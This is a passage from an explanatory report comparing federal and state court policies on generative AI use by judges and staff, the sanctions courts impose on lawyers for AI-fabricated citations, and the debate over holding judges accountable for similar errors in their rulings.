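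In January 2026 Rodriguez, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel and Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, also founded the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It is open only to judges and holds roughly quarterly forums where members can ask each other for advice without vendors present. Law360 reported that it had about 350 members by June. Rodriguez recommended a free course from the National Center for State Courts that is open to federal judges. The consortium and the course are both voluntary, so they are least likely to reach judges who have no interest in AI, who may be the least prepared to notice when a clerk or intern has used it.

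## How do the federal measures compare with state court policies and with sanctions on lawyers?

AI training is optional for federal judges, but New York's state courts bar anyone from using generative AI for court work until they have completed a course. Several states, including New York, require what the federal guidance only suggests. Lawyers who appear in federal court also work under firmer rules than the judges do.

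### What three states require

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in October 2025, the same month Neals and Wingate wrote to Conrad. It applies to all the system's judges and employees when they use a court-owned device or do court work on any other device. They may use only AI products on an approved list. They may not put confidential information into an AI system outside the courts' control, or upload any document filed in a case, even a public one, because a court may later seal the record. They must also thoroughly review whatever the AI produces.

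Wingate's clerk would have broken this policy just by using Perplexity, which was not on the October 2025 list. The CorMedix opinion is a harder case because the list included the free version of ChatGPT. The policy warns that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research, but it does so in an explanatory section, not in the mandatory rules. It is also unclear whether an unpaid intern counts as an employee. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) from New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence raised the possibility of reassessing ChatGPT's approval once everyone had Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps data inside the court system.

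California leaves more to each court. The state's Judicial Council adopted Rule 10.430 on July 18, 2025, which gave any court that did not ban generative AI until December 15 to adopt a policy on it. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) sets out what each policy must contain, including a duty to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct errors. The rule defines court staff to include volunteers and anyone else working for the court, so it clearly covers interns.

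Courts must also label work they give the public if its final version consists "entirely" of AI output. This duty is narrow because, as worded, it would not cover an AI-generated notice in which a clerk had rewritten one paragraph. The model policy that the California courts' Artificial Intelligence Task Force issued in February 2025 required a label when a "substantial portion" of the work was AI-generated.

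The council covered judges' work on cases separately, in Standard 10.80, which uses "should" where the rule uses "must". Judges should verify AI material, including anything others prepared for them, and consider whether to disclose its use. This is close to the federal advice. But the mandatory rule covers staff use of AI "for any purpose", including helping with an opinion. A California law clerk must therefore check an AI-assisted draft, while the judge who signs it is only advised to. The arrangement is odd, but it puts the binding duty on staff, who used AI in both federal cases.

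Pennsylvania's Supreme Court issued an interim policy on September 9, 2025, effective December 8. Court leaders must approve a tool before anyone uses it, according to a tracker of court AI rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Justices Issue Rules on AI Use for State’s Courts* (2025) reported that users are responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated information in their work. The policy also names permitted tasks, while the federal guidance only encourages courts to consider naming them. These tasks include summaries, preliminary legal research and first drafts of communications, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can Judges Use AI?*

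Pennsylvania judges can also ask the state's Judicial Ethics Advisory Board about a use they are unsure of. Pennsylvania JEAB's *General Ethics Guidance No. 2-2025* (2025) explains that, under the board's rules, following one of its advisory opinions carries "substantial weight" if a question of discipline arises later. Relying on the board's general guidance gives less protection.

The table sets the federal guidance, as Conrad summarized it, beside the New York and California texts.

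| | Federal guidance | New York | California: staff, and judges' work outside cases | California: judges' work on cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | Yes | Yes, if the court allows generative AI | No |
| Published? | Summary only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved tools | Courts should consider defining tasks for them | Only listed products | Each court decides | No list in the standard |
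| Confidentiality | Recommendations, with details unpublished | No confidential or filed material in outside systems | No nonpublic information in public systems | Same limit, as advice |
| Checking | Recommended | Required | Reasonable steps required | Reasonable steps advised |
| Disclosure | Users should consider it | No duty | Required if public work is entirely AI output | Judges should consider it |
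| Enforcement | None known | Existing conduct rules | No penalty in the rule | No penalty in the standard |

State and federal court policies are most alike on disclosure. None of these texts requires a judge to tell the parties that AI helped write an ordinary opinion that people have edited.

### Why states can require more

New York's courts have one chief administrative judge, Joseph Zayas, who set up the advisory committee in 2024. The committee drafted the policy, court leaders suggested changes, and the approved version applied systemwide. One technology division decides which products are safe to use. The federal judiciary has no equivalent, since the AO can only advise.

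California's Judicial Council can also make rules for every court in the state, yet it chose "should" for judges' work on cases, so having a central authority explains only part of the difference. The council may have shared the federal judiciary's worry about telling judges how to reach decisions. Under New York's policy, individual judges may still forbid their staff to use an approved product for a particular task, so a ban like Neals's could stand there.

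No published study appears to show that mandatory policies reduce errors in rulings. New York tested Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees, and the advisory committee reported mostly positive early feedback, but that mainly shows that people liked the tool. A proper test would compare the number of AI errors in rulings before and after a policy took effect. The CorMedix opinion is a reason for caution about relying on mandates to prevent errors, because the intern broke a rule stricter than New York's. For now, the better argument for a mandate is that it establishes in advance who must check the work.

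### How courts sanction lawyers

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has probably not made a reasonable inquiry. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge can also act without a request by ordering the lawyer to explain why sanctions should not follow. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter a repeat.

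Courts also have inherent powers to punish bad-faith conduct that the rules do not adequately cover, and they can bar a lawyer from a case. Appeals courts discipline lawyers under their own rules. A judge can also refer a lawyer to the state bar authorities, who run separate proceedings and can seek suspension or disbarment. The code of conduct for judges expects them to take "appropriate action" when they have reliable information about a lawyer's misconduct, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate that this may include such a referral.

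The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found bad faith, based on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that quotes the order. The lawyers had kept defending the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

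Later penalties vary widely:

- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon issued orders in December 2025 and March 2026 that produced the largest recorded US figure involving a lawyer, $110,204.38. The court held that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supposedly supported was a cover-up and not a correction.
- In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026. It wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming".
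- In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each in June 2026 and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It also told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and "disclose its source".

Courts have removed some lawyers from their cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after three filings contained fictitious or inaccurate citations and holdings. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. *A Pox On Everyone’s House* (Embry, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a Mississippi court disqualified all four attorneys in one case.

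### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these decisions. On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 worldwide, including 1,492 in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 worldwide in late December 2025, so the total tripled in less than ten months.

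Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, though in a few of them nobody confirmed that AI was used. It omits fake citations that no court noticed, and an entry does not necessarily mean that the court imposed a sanction. Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Of the lawyer entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment of more than one dollar, with a median of $3,000. More than half record neither, even if the two groups do not overlap.

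The federal judiciary has no such count of its own. Conrad told the Senate that the AO knew of some cases anecdotally but did not "systematically track such activity at the national level". It collects data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, where a statute requires it. The Fifth Circuit used Charlotin's figure in its *Fletcher* opinion. Without better records, the judiciary cannot easily tell whether similar mistakes bring similar penalties in different courts, or whether penalties deter anyone.

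### When the error is the judge's

An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check the other side's citations, and the judge's staff may check them too. When the error is in a ruling, the side that won has little reason to complain, and the side that lost must complain to the judge who will decide the rest of the case. Lawyers complained in both the New Jersey and Mississippi cases, but some would keep quiet.

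The investigation of errors also differs between lawyers and judges. A judge can make a lawyer explain a fake citation under oath and usually publishes the result, naming the lawyer. Mississippi could only ask Wingate to explain his errors, and he refused. Neither he nor Neals gave an explanation until a senator wrote to them.

The parties' usual remedies are to ask the judge to reconsider or to appeal, but an appeal can take a long time to become available. A defendant generally cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss a suit until the case ends, so CorMedix's practical remedy was to write to Neals. Parties usually cannot appeal temporary restraining orders either. The Mississippi case reached the Fifth Circuit because Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which a party can appeal immediately.

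On October 22, 2026, fifteen months after the faulty order, the Fifth Circuit threw out that injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge. Robinson (2026) reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the court cited "extraordinarily grave errors", confirmed that *Cousins* does not exist, and faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional or sanction Wingate.

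In the opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and the panel "lucky" that the state had filed a copy of the original order, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The appeals court needed that order to review what had happened, which weakens Wingate's case for removing it.

Moving a case to another judge is the closest judicial equivalent to disqualifying a lawyer, though appeals courts rarely do it. Reassignment protects the parties from further errors by the same judge but does not discipline the judge.

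The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 sets a separate procedure for disciplining federal judges. Anyone can file a complaint with the circuit, and the circuit's chief judge can also start one. The chief judge then dismisses the complaint, closes it because the judge has already corrected the problem, or appoints a committee to investigate. After an investigation, the circuit's judicial council can reprimand the judge privately or publicly, or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases. Only Congress can remove a life-tenured judge, through impeachment.

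No complaint against Neals or Wingate appears to be public, but one could exist because the process is largely confidential and published orders often omit names. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Judicial Complaint No. 11-26-90094*, for example, the chief judge wrote only that an attorney had complained about "a United States district judge". A complaint about either ruling would face obstacles because the Act allows a chief judge to dismiss complaints that directly concern the merits of a decision, and both judges could point to the new safeguards in their chambers as corrective action.

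### Is there a double standard?

Christina Frohock, the Miami law professor, told Law360 that the duty to explain AI errors is "a one-way street". The recent sanctions orders support her view. The Ninth Circuit instructed in *Lnu* that a lawyer who finds an invented citation should immediately disclose where it came from. Neals took almost three months to disclose the use of ChatGPT, and Wingate at first called his errors clerical. A lawyer who did the same could have expected a heavier penalty for it.

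The comparison is imperfect because many lawyers in Charlotin's database received only a warning, and no court has found that either judge knew about the errors when the rulings came out. But courts hold lawyers responsible for what they sign even when someone else did the research. Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics scholar, would apply a similar standard to judges. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he said judges should read every case they cite, whether it came from AI or a clerk.

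The main defense of the present system is that appeals correct judges' mistakes, and that judges who fear punishment may stop deciding cases independently. This argument is strong when the mistake is one of legal judgment. In the Fifth Circuit's opinion, for example, Smith wrote that the district court, or perhaps "its AI agent", had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the result. If an accusation like Smith's could lead to discipline, a judge might be punished for an unpopular ruling, with carelessness as the stated reason.

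The argument is much weaker for invented authorities. Whether *Cousins* exists is a question of fact, and a judge can check it without giving up any independence. Appeals are also a poor way to find out how an error happened. Bruce Green, the Fordham ethics professor, asked in the same article whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that two judges had accidentally released drafts that both misused AI. An appeals court reviews the case before it and would not normally investigate how often a judge's chambers issues unchecked drafts.

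Requiring judges to explain such errors publicly would address much of the complaint without punishing anyone. A judge can say which tool produced a fake citation and who failed to check it without revealing the deliberations in the case.

A New York bill would go further by treating "fabricated legal authority" in a state judge's order as misconduct, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the bill in November 2026 and plans to push for its passage in 2027. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can already admonish or remove judges, would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction.

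The bill focuses on statutes and cases that do not exist, so it mostly avoids punishing judges for their legal views. But while it would cover a citation like *Cousins*, it would perhaps not cover the false quotations from real decisions in the CorMedix opinion, or the plaintiffs named in the Mississippi order who had never sued.
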